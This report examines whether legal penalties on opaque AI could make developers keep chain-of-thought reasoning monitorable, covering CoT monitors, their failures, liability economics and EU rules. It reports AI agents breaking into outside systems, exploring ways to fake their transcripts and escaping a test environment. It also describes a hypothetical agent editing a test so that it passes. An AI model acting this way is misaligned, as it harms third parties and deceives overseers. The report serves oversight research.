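# Could Legal Penalties on Opaque AI Push Developers Toward Reasoning That Can Be Monitored?

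## What is monitorable reasoning, and what would it mean to penalise opacity?

A reasoning model is an AI language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it answers a question or takes an action. Developers can read this text or scan it with software, which gives them a chance to notice a harmful plan before the model carries it out. A model is monitorable to the extent that an overseer can use observable information, including the chain of thought, to identify properties of the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Opacity here means technical inscrutability, where nobody can recover the reasons for a system's behaviour even with full access to it.

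An opacity penalty is any legal rule that leaves a developer worse off because its system is inscrutable. A regulator could fine the developer or bar the system from sale, or a court could presume that the developer was at fault when the system did damage. Such a rule is meant to push developers to build systems whose reasoning people can read. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, treats unmonitorable AI as a problem of accountability. It opens with an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents spent several days working to gain unauthorised access to systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that many people think better monitoring of the agents' chains of thought could have stopped the episode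 much sooner.

### Why hard reasoning has ended up in text

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on long lists of numbers called activations. Nearly all leading systems use a version of this design, called the Transformer. Information in a Transformer moves up the stack and across to later tokens. It can get from a high layer back to a low one only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass. So when a problem takes more steps in a row than the stack allows, the model has to write something down. Hashim compares the result to the working a person jots down during a hard maths problem.

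Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this argument into a measurement in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the number of computing steps a model can take in a row without passing through readable text, where a step is a simple operation such as adding two numbers. For four models in Google's Gemma 3 family, they calculated upper limits ranging from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

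How the limit on depth grows with the length of the text matters more than its size. In a Transformer with *L* layers, activations of width *D* and a text of *T* tokens, depth grows in proportion to *L* × (log *T* + log *D*). Because only the logarithm of the text's length counts, a text of 131,072 tokens adds about 17 steps per layer. A recurrent network carries an internal state from each token to the next, and its depth grows as (*L* + *T*) × log *D*, so the same text contributes the full 131,072, multiplied by log *D*. Latent reasoning, multi-step reasoning that stays in a model's internal numerical states, therefore has to be fairly short in a Transformer but can be very long in some other designs.

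People may still be unable to understand what the model writes, because it could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that current models mostly do not, because they first learn to predict text that humans wrote and pick up the human meanings of the words. The paper's "externalised reasoning property" is the claim that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default humans can understand what it writes there.

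The way developers train reasoning models also makes their reasoning easier to monitor. After the first stage of training, they use reinforcement learning, which in its simplest form rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the model reached it. This training penalises answers that openly admit to cheating but puts no such direct pressure on the chain of thought, which can therefore contain things that the answer would leave out.

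### What a CoT monitor does

A chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads a model's chain of thought and other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the case to a person.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a billing program that fails one of its forty automatic tests. After two failed repairs, the agent's chain of thought reads: "The rounding bug is deep in the library. Quicker to change the expected total in the test file so it passes." A monitor that reads this line can stop the agent before it edits the file. If the agent went ahead, someone who checked only the test results would see all forty tests pass.

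*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formalises the benefit of reading a chain of thought. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the chain of thought and *O* the output, and suppose the monitor has to predict some property of the output, such as whether the code bypasses its tests. The uplift is the monitor's performance with the chain of thought minus its performance with the prompt alone. A key quantity is the conditional mutual information *I*(*Z*;*O*|*X*), which measures how much the chain of thought reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. If it is zero, reading the chain of thought doesn't help the monitor. In the billing example it is high, because nothing in the request hints at a doctored test, while the agent's own words nearly settle whether there is one.

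The example also has a weakness, which is that the agent did not need to write its plan down, because changing one number in a file takes no long reasoning. It wrote the plan out of what Korbak and colleagues call a propensity to think out loud, and a model with different training might not have done so. They put more trust in necessity, where the model cannot do the task without writing. Sabotaging a project over several weeks without being detected would probably require written reasoning, but they say it is an open question whether most serious harms would.

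### Faithful, legible and monitorable

Monitorability is easy to confuse with legibility and faithfulness. Legibility is how easily a human or another model can read and follow a chain of thought. Faithfulness is how accurately the chain of thought reflects the causes of the model's answer, so a legible chain of thought can still be wrong about why the model answered as it did.

A medical experiment shows that a chain of thought can be readable and necessary for the model's answer, yet omit something that influenced that answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked language models to diagnose difficult thyroid cases from symptoms, laboratory values and patient details. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without a chain of thought, which rules out the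 possibility that the text only justified an answer the model already had. Then they compared how often the model got the diagnosis right with and without a given detail. If the rates were 50% and 40%, at least a fifth of the correct answers would have depended on that detail. By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, but the chains of thought almost never mentioned its influence. Anyone who relied on them to check whether sex had affected the diagnosis would have been misled.

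A monitor can miss errors even when it can see the reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three language models judge analyses of security flaws in code. The jurors saw the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. In one case, the model under review claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. That is impossible because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. The jury accepted the claim unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Monitorability therefore depends on who or what is monitoring, so a developer cannot judge it from the text alone.

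Conversely, an incomplete chain of thought can be good enough to monitor. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR suggests treating the chain of thought more as a tool the model uses for memory and planning than as a purported story about its reasoning. The billing agent's chain of thought could leave out most of what went on inside the model, and a monitor would still catch the line about the test file. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the chain of thought has to include the incriminating part in a form the monitor can read.

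A statute that simply required "readable reasoning" would thus secure legibility and possibly little else.

### Opacity and secrecy

Companies also withhold reasoning that people could read. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) objects that users of OpenAI's o3 model tend to see only a sanitised summary of its chain of thought. Li and colleagues point out that such a summary may drop the hedging and backtracking that a monitor would need to judge how confident the model was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

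This is secrecy, and a law can fix it by ordering the company to give the original text to an auditor, a court or the public. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declines to recommend public disclosure in its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), arguing that it would push developers to tidy up the text for outside readers.

Ordering a developer to disclose records does not reduce technical opacity. If a court obtained every activation that a latent-reasoning system computed on the day of an accident, it would have an enormous table of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such numbers mean, but the Frontier Model Forum judges that their methods cannot yet give as much insight as CoT monitoring. For now, a law that targets technical opacity has to influence the choices developers make when they design and train a system.

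### Why readable reasoning might not last

Those choices were the main concern of Korbak and colleagues, whose 2025 position paper brought together researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They called CoT monitoring an imperfect but valuable extra layer of safety and warned that several developments could end it:

- **More reinforcement learning.** If developers reward only correct answers and do so on a much larger scale, the text may drift away from legible English.
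- **Direct grading of the chain of thought.** A developer might reward text that is shorter, more polite or in a certain style, and the model may then learn to produce text of that kind whatever is driving its answer.
- **Indirect pressure.** The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can spill over into the reasoning.
- **New architectures.** A model that reasons in its activations might not need to write any of its thoughts down.

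Some of this has since happened, partly by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward signal during training, and the same error affected two other models. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded chains of thought in some training runs for several released models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In September 2026, a dispute broke out over a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, an architecture that runs some layers repeatedly before the model writes its next word.

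Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer whose model became less monitorable during training might go back to an earlier version. They accepted that a small loss of monitorability could be worth a dramatic improvement in alignment, meaning how well a model's aims match what its developers intend. They did not ask for legislation. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that most policy interventions in this area have complex trade-offs, but that measuring monitorability and using the measurements have no significant downsides.

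All of these requests are voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum likewise asks developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, "all else equal", but that condition seldom holds in a competitive market. A developer that moves to an opaque design keeps the gain in speed or capability, while much of the added risk falls on other people. The usual argument for a legal penalty is that it would make the developer bear more of that risk.

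### From a rule to real visibility

For an opacity penalty to achieve its purpose, four things have to happen in sequence:

1. The rule makes opacity more expensive for the developer.
2. The expense is large enough to change a design.
3. The new design is more readable than the one the developer would otherwise have built.
4. The readable part reflects what actually drives the system's behaviour.

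A penalty may not make opacity more expensive for the developer if a court cannot tell an opaque system from a readable one, or if contracts shift the liability to customers. The added expense may also be too small to change the developer's design. Hashim notes that recurrent depth is commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, and a company that gains more from the design than it expects to lose in fines will keep the design and pay the fines.

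A developer might also change its design and satisfy the rule without making the system any easier to read. Suppose a law capped opaque serial depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the measure that an assessor could apply before training starts, which would suit a regulator well. But this version is designed not to account for ordinary later training, including training that makes the chain of thought illegible in practice, so a model could stay under the cap even if its chain of thought were unreadable. The paper recommends the measure only as a complement to direct tests of monitorability.

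The last link is the hardest to check from outside. The thyroid diagnoses came with clear reasoning that left out an influence on the answer, even though no one had trained those models to hide it. A legal penalty could give companies a motive to do so. If clean-looking reasoning protects a company from liability, the company has a reason to train its models to produce it, and their explanations may then satisfy the rule without revealing what drove the behaviour.

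As an illustration, if each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all four would hold only about 41% of the time. The links also conflict, because a heavier penalty is more likely to change a design but increases the incentive to produce text that merely looks safe.

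## How could a legal penalty change what a developer builds?

The case for opacity penalties begins with O'Keefe and Winter's claim that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. They hold that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability, meaning how far people can examine what a system is doing and why. Their essay includes the Hugging Face break-in among several incidents. Researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May 2026. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a third party's test environment and hacked several companies.

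After an incident like these, somebody has to work out what the agent was trying to do and who should have prevented it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that understanding an agent's rationale is critical for assigning liability and for contesting a decision. They consider an agent that uses criminal means to carry out a harmless command, and argue that it would be unjust to hold the person who gave the command fully responsible. A readable record of the agent's reasoning might help a court distinguish that person from one who had hinted at the crime.

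An opaque design can therefore harm other people in two ways. It may cause more accidents, because no monitor catches the plan in time, and it may weaken every law that depends on proof, because nobody can reconstruct the plan afterwards. Economists call such harms externalities, and their standard remedy is a charge equal to the cost of the harm.

### Why fault is hard to prove against a black box

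Lawyers can cross-examine a person and read the emails, letters and memos that person left behind. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that a machine-learning system may provide neither kind of evidence. The court can also infer little about the people who built or used the system, since they may have been unable to foresee what it would do. Intent and causation, two of the most common requirements in American law, then become very hard to prove.

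In a market manipulation case, for example, the claimant has to show that the trader meant to move the price, but a trader who runs a black-box program may not know in advance what it will buy or sell. Other tests in constitutional, securities and antitrust law depend on the reasons for a decision, which nobody can state if the program's reasoning is opaque. Causation is similarly hard to prove because the claimant normally has to show that the injury was a reasonably foreseeable result of what the defendant did.

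Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that if liability depends on intention, the use of AI programs might escape liability altogether, since current programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. Criminal law has the same gap, because a prosecutor who charges a company generally needs a human being with a guilty mind. Slabe (2026) therefore proposes a new corporate offence in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*.

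Bathaee expects detailed transparency rules to keep new AI companies out of the market. He also doubts that developers can make every kind of system more transparent, and requiring it would amount to banning the systems they can't. He would instead put liability on a sliding scale. When a person uses AI as one input to a decision, he thinks the existing legal tests still work to some extent. When the AI acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what constraints its creators or users placed on it, and how vigilantly they monitored it.

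This sliding scale is an opacity penalty, because the same accident costs a developer more if its system was inscrutable. It also looks more practical now than in 2018. Bathaee was writing about neural networks that produced only a prediction, so a developer could often do little about their opacity. The developer of a reasoning model can choose a design that has to write out its longer reasoning. The resulting text is a little like the trail of memos a human employee leaves, although, as the thyroid diagnoses showed, it can omit something that affected the outcome.

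*The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) argues instead that responsibility should depend on how each actor behaved given what it knew of the system's tendencies. That seems fair to a developer that had no warning. But a company that expects to be judged by what it knew has a reason not to examine its system too closely, unless courts also consider what it should have found out.

### Making ignorance expensive

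When a contract does not cover some question, a court fills the gap with a default rule. The traditional approach is to pick the term that most parties would have wanted. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that lawmakers should sometimes instead pick a term that the better-informed party dislikes, so that it has to reveal what it knows to get a different one. They called this a penalty default.

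The classic illustration is the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*. A mill stood idle because a carrier delivered its broken crankshaft late, and the court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, which the carrier had no reason to expect. That rule gives a mill owner who knows that a delay would be ruinous a reason to tell the carrier in advance. The carrier can then take more care or charge a higher price.

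A presumption of fault for opaque AI would work similarly, in that the developer would lose the case unless it could show how the system came to act as it did. For some facts, this should work much as Ayres and Gertner intended. Unlike an injured person, the developer knows which architecture it used, whether it graded the chain of thought during training, and how the model scored on tests of monitorability. The presumption gives the developer a reason to disclose these facts.

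The developer of an opaque system may not know why the system took a particular action. The developer then has no explanation to reveal and can only invest in finding one, either by paying for interpretability research or by building a different system. How much it invests depends on the chance of success. If an explanation would save the company $10 million in expected liability, and a research programme has a one-in-four chance of producing one, the company should spend no more than $2.5 million on the programme. If the chance is close to zero, the presumption works as a tax on opaque systems, which might persuade a developer to drop the design but will not produce any information about systems already in use.

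So a penalty default is more promising for influencing design choices than for extracting explanations after an accident. Even then, the analogy with contracts is loose. The mill owner and the carrier could bargain with each other, but a stranger whose computer an agent breaks into never negotiated with the developer. The developer has to satisfy a court instead, and it has little reason to find the true explanation if the court will accept any fluent one.

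### The developer's calculation

Whether a penalty changes a design depends on how it compares with the gain from opacity. Suppose that a developer is choosing between an opaque design (O) and a legible one (L) and cares only about expected profit. Let p be the chance that the system causes serious harm, q the chance that a court then holds the developer liable, and D the damages it would have to pay. A regulator may also fine the developer an amount F for using the opaque design, and d is the chance that it does so. Finally, g is the extra profit from the opaque design before any legal costs. The developer will choose the legible design if:

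p_O q_O D + dF − p_L q_L D > g

The left side is the expected legal cost of the opaque design minus that of the legible one.

Suppose g is $200 million, D is $1 billion, and either design has a 2% chance of causing harm. Under ordinary fault rules, a court would hold the developer liable in 20% of cases where harm occurs, whichever design it chose. The expected legal costs are therefore equal, and the developer picks the opaque design. If a new presumption of fault raises q to 70% for the opaque design only, that design's expected cost rises by 2% × 50% × $1 billion, or $10 million. This is a twentieth of what the developer gains from the opaque design, so it doesn't switch. A $900 million fine that the regulator has a 30% chance of imposing adds another $270 million to the expected cost, which is enough to make the developer switch.

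| Legal change, with g at $200 million | Added cost of the opaque design | Does the developer switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of fault raises q from 20% to 70% | $10 million | No |
| Certain liability if opaque, none if legible | $20 million | No |
| $900 million fine, but only after an accident | At most $18 million | No |
| $900 million fine with a 30% chance | $270 million | Yes |
| The same presumption, with damages of $30 billion | $300 million | Yes |

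The presumption is weak here because it matters only after an accident, and accidents are rare. A fine has the same weakness if the regulator has to wait for an accident, since d then cannot exceed 2%. To change the design, the law has to penalize opacity before an accident happens, or the potential damages have to be enormous. On these numbers, the presumption alone would be enough only if damages exceeded $20 billion, while the fine would be enough if d exceeded about 22%. A regulator would have difficulty reaching even 22% if it had no reliable test for opacity or kept losing on appeal.

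A penalty that changes the design may not be worthwhile. Both designs in the example have the same chance of causing harm, so the fine makes the developer give up $200 million without preventing any accidents. That could still be worthwhile if legibility helped victims get compensation or taught developers how to make later systems safer. If the legible design instead halved the risk to 1%, an accident would have to cause more than $20 billion in harm for prevention alone to justify the loss.

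The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice. A developer may worry about its reputation, or have customers who will pay more for a system they can audit, and either would reduce g. Competition could keep g high, since a developer that switches alone may lose customers to opaque rivals, and one that stays opaque after its rivals switch may win customers from them. The developer also has to guess at p, which is particularly hard for a new architecture.

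### What economic models say about explanation rules

Economists have built fuller models of rules that require simplicity or explanation, and some of the results are discouraging. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models a regulator and a lender that uses an algorithm to predict which borrowers will repay. Their interests differ somewhat, for example because the regulator cares more about racial disparities. The regulator can also take in only limited information about the algorithm.

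Blattner, Nelson and Spiess show that it is inefficient for the regulator to allow only algorithms simple enough to understand completely if the best algorithm is sufficiently complex and the two parties' interests are not too far apart. Allowing a complex algorithm and auditing it can do better, but the audit has to target the source of the conflict, such as racial disparities. A tool that summarises how the algorithm behaves on average will generally be inefficient. When they applied their model to consumer lending, complex algorithms with targeted audits outperformed simple, fully transparent ones.

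The warning about simplicity applies only partly to reasoning models. A chain of thought does not make the underlying network simple, and a developer can build a Transformer of any size that writes out its reasoning. The result therefore applies more to rules that require every component to be interpretable than to rules that favour written reasoning. The assumption that interests are not too far apart is also less safe for AI agents, which may pursue aims that neither the regulator nor the developer shares. The point about audits seems more robust, because a regulator worried about agents tampering with tests will probably learn more from checking for tampering than from a general description of how the model reasons.

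*Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two competing firms, consumers who differ from one another, and a policymaker who tries to maximise total welfare. In this model, a duty to explain may be redundant, and a duty to explain fully can leave both the firms and the consumers worse off because it removes one of the ways the firms can differ from each other.

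This result depends on explanations being part of what the firms sell to their customers. Monitoring an AI agent largely benefits people who aren't customers, such as the companies whose systems it might otherwise attack, and there is no obvious way to charge them for that protection. The model is a reasonable argument for caution about requiring every product to explain itself to its users, but it is of little use in predicting whether a developer would keep its AI's reasoning readable for the sake of third parties.

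*Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) models liability for an algorithm that advises a human, such as a doctor reading scans. The manufacturer chooses the algorithm's quality and price, and the user decides whether to buy it and how much thought to put into the final decision. If users judge the algorithm's accuracy correctly, making them liable for all the harm is best. They pay less for a riskier algorithm, so the manufacturer still has a reason to invest in quality.

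In a liability model of advisory algorithms, the manufacturer can offer lower quality if users overestimate the algorithm, but making the manufacturer liable for all harm leaves users no reason to think for themselves. A negligence rule, under which the manufacturer pays only if quality falls below a set minimum, generally gives the best outcome. By analogy, a law that required a minimum level of monitorability might work better than one that made the developer liable for all harm, since the business that deploys an agent would still have a reason to act on the monitor's warnings. The analogy holds only if a court can measure monitorability, and the model does not cover agents that act on their own.

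### Would strict liability be enough?

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was. If victims always identify the developer and sue, q is 100% for both designs, and the left side of the decision rule simplifies to (p_O − p_L)D. If monitoring cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 1% and damages are $1 billion, the legible design saves the developer $10 million on average, which equals the expected harm that monitoring prevents. No court has to decide whether the system was readable, and the developer gains nothing from a chain of thought that merely looks safe. Strict liability therefore already rewards monitoring that prevents harm, so a separate opacity penalty may be unnecessary.

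Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues for extending strict liability to advanced AI, so that judges and juries would not have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what a responsible design looks like. American courts already apply strict liability to activities such as dynamite blasting, where a serious risk remains even if everyone takes reasonable care. Bathaee objects that strict liability cannot encourage precautions against effects nobody can foresee. But a developer can know that an unmonitored agent is riskier than a monitored one without foreseeing a specific accident, and it can respond by choosing another design or delaying a release.

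The Hugging Face incident offers some support for strict liability. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team "more than a day before" the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because it is the company's own and the agents had looked into ways of faking their transcripts. If it is roughly right, the agents' reasoning was readable enough and OpenAI failed to read it in time. A penalty on opaque designs would not have addressed that failure, but strict liability would have given the company a reason to turn the monitor on.

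But strict liability is not yet the general rule in the United States. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that since 1998 American courts have tended to judge defective designs by weighing risk against utility, a test closer to negligence. Porcaro accepts that his proposal "isn't a slam-dunk", because the doctrine of ultrahazardous activities has traditionally covered physical harm and not stolen data. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also thinks the law would have to change before AI companies were held liable for what their systems do. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

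Even if legislators adopted strict liability, developers would have too little incentive to monitor in some cases, most clearly when an accident would do more damage than they could pay for. Suppose an accident would do $50 billion of damage and monitoring would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. Monitoring then prevents $500 million of expected harm, well above the $200 million that the opaque design earns. But a developer with $10 billion in assets can pay at most $10 billion, so switching would save it only $100 million in expected liability, and it keeps the opaque design. It could, however, pay a $900 million fine for opacity levied before any accident.

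Insurance can also weaken the incentive. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report that some workshop participants doubted liability would have much effect, because insurers would pay many of the claims. Liability then improves safety only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help reduce it, and cyber insurance does not seem to have improved security practices much. If an insurer charges the same premium for both designs, the liability terms in the decision rule cancel out, and strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the legible one.

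Developers have less reason to prevent harm that is spread across many people, because few victims will sue over small losses. If a billing agent overcharges 50 million people by $20 each, the losses total $1 billion. If claims cover only 5% of that, cutting the risk of the overcharging from 2% to 1% would save the developer just $500,000 in expected damages. Class actions, in which many claimants sue together, can close some of the gap between losses and claims.

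Undetected harm may be the best reason to treat opacity separately. OpenAI did not realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach until nearly a week afterwards, according to reporting that Porcaro cites, and a subtler attack might never have led back to the company. Opacity could make such cases more common. Suppose an opaque design has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, but investigators would trace the harm to the developer only 30% of the time. The developer's expected liability is $6 million. A legible design has a 1% chance of causing the same harm, but its records let investigators trace it 90% of the time, so the expected liability is $9 million. Strict liability would then favour the more dangerous system. Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026) summarises a related argument that fear of litigation leads AI companies to document fewer incidents.

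In principle, courts could correct for this by dividing the damages by the chance of detection. The developer of the opaque system would pay about $3.3 billion when caught, and the developer of the legible one about $1.1 billion. Expected liability would then be $20 million and $10 million, in line with the harm each design causes. This adjustment would in effect penalize opacity, and to make it, a court would need to estimate how much harm had gone unnoticed.

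## Which laws already make opacity costly?

No law in force in December 2026 makes a developer pay higher damages because its system was hard to read, or fines a developer merely for building such a system. Most of the relevant laws require disclosure instead. The main exception is a new European directive on defective products, which lets a court presume a defect when a product is too complex for an injured person to prove one. Older rules on credit, hiring and personal data also require explanations, but mostly of decisions about individuals.

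| Law | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of opacity |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Demands disclosure |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Penalises some opacity |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Little effect until the high-risk rules apply | Demands an explanation |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Demands disclosure and indirectly penalises opacity |
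| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Demands disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Demands disclosure |
| American design-defect law | In force, but untested on this point | Neither so far |

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks about reasoning

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control, from the most capable general-purpose models. It leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is the part that deals with reasoning.

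A company that follows the Code sends a Model Report to the AI Office by the time it releases a model. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable. Measure 7.5, which bears most directly on opacity, calls for information about material changes in the risk landscape, including anything that affects how well safety measures work, "e.g. if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans". Another example it gives is a new architecture that materially improves efficiency or capability.

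Measure 7.1 requires a high-level description of the model's architecture and training, and of how these differ from the company's other models. A developer that adopted recurrent depth would therefore have to tell the AI Office, even if it told nobody else. This description could be somewhat vague, but Measure 10.1 also requires the company to keep a detailed description of the architecture, which the AI Office can request.

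Under Measure 7.3, the company describes each safety mitigation and its limitations. The Code gives the example that training on examples of bad behaviour may make future bad behaviour harder to identify. Training a model to stop writing suspicious thoughts can have a similar effect, so a company that had done this should report that its monitor might now miss some of those thoughts. The company also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any records of the model's actions that matter for understanding a risk.

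These are all duties to disclose. Measure 5.1 instead requires companies to use "appropriate" mitigations. Its examples include removing training data that could produce "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" and using emerging methods to make chain-of-thought reasoning transparent. A company can choose other mitigations, so for now the measure neither penalises opacity nor requires anyone to disclose it. It could become stricter, because under the Code's preamble, appropriate measures should often at least match the state of the art. If most leading developers learned to keep reasoning faithful, a developer that didn't try might struggle to defend its choice.

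Measure 3.5 may slightly favour opaque designs. After release, a company has to give independent evaluators free access to its most capable models and to their chains of thought, "if available", so a developer whose model reasons internally has less to disclose than one whose model reasons in text. An appendix partly offsets this by giving the teams that evaluate a model access to its activations where appropriate, but the teams may not be able to interpret them.

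### When a less readable model triggers new duties

A company has to update its Model Report if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 gives several examples, including serious incidents, changes in the model's capabilities or propensities, and developments that cast doubt on earlier evaluations. It doesn't list a loss of legibility, so whether such a loss requires an update depends on the company's original case.

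A developer that relies on monitoring to justify its model's safety can take on more duties than one that doesn't. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that the risk of sabotage is acceptable because a monitor reads the model's chain of thought, and further training then turns that text into shorthand the monitor can't understand. The developer's argument no longer holds, so it must update its report. If it made the change deliberately, it must also complete a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Had the developer instead argued that its model was well aligned and posed little risk even without a monitor, the same shorthand might not require it to do anything until its next six-monthly update.

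OpenAI has already made an argument of the second kind. According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), the company reported that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Martino Lena objects that the Code gives companies too much discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the Code turns the monitorability reporting researchers requested in 2025 into a filing to the AI Office. The filing lets officials challenge OpenAI's argument, but it does not require the company to build a more readable model.

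In principle, the Code could still keep an opaque model off the market. One appendix lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of systemic risk, and a company may not release a model whose risks are unacceptable. The company must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty in its assessments, and that margin should be larger if nobody can follow the model's reasoning. But the company itself sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny.

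Another appendix puts a small burden on developers who use opaque architectures. A company can skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, provided that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known difference, including in its architecture, that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk. A new flagship model would usually fail the benchmark condition anyway. The exemption matters more for a cheaper model that matches an older one, and lower cost is one of the main attractions of recurrent depth. If the new architecture was known to differ in a way that could foreseeably make such a model materially riskier, the developer would have to arrange an outside evaluation, for which at least 20 business days is generally appropriate under the Code.

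### What signing means, and what the AI Office can do

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and that the Commission will then focus on whether they follow it. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and can expect more requests for information and access. Signing does not guarantee compliance, and a signatory can withdraw at any time.

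The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list, and Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that it had announced that year that it would not sign. The Act's duties apply to companies that sell models in the EU, whether or not they sign the code.

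The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information (Article 91 of the Act), and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk (Article 92). It can also require a company to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who raised the possibility of a recall "in extreme cases" after the summer's incidents. However, the Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, and an opaque model may be harder to evaluate.

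Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives incomplete or misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a required measure. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, 3% is $900 million, the same fine as in the earlier example of a developer choosing between two designs. That developer would switch to the legible design if the chance of paying the fine exceeded about 22%.

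A company can avoid much of this risk without changing its model's design. If it accurately reports that its new model is harder to monitor, it has met that reporting duty, and to impose a fine the Commission would have to show that the company's risk assessment or mitigations were inadequate. The chance of a fine for opacity itself may therefore be well below 22%, while the chance of a fine for concealing it could be higher. Enforcement also depends on staffing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

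### What the Commission has asked this autumn

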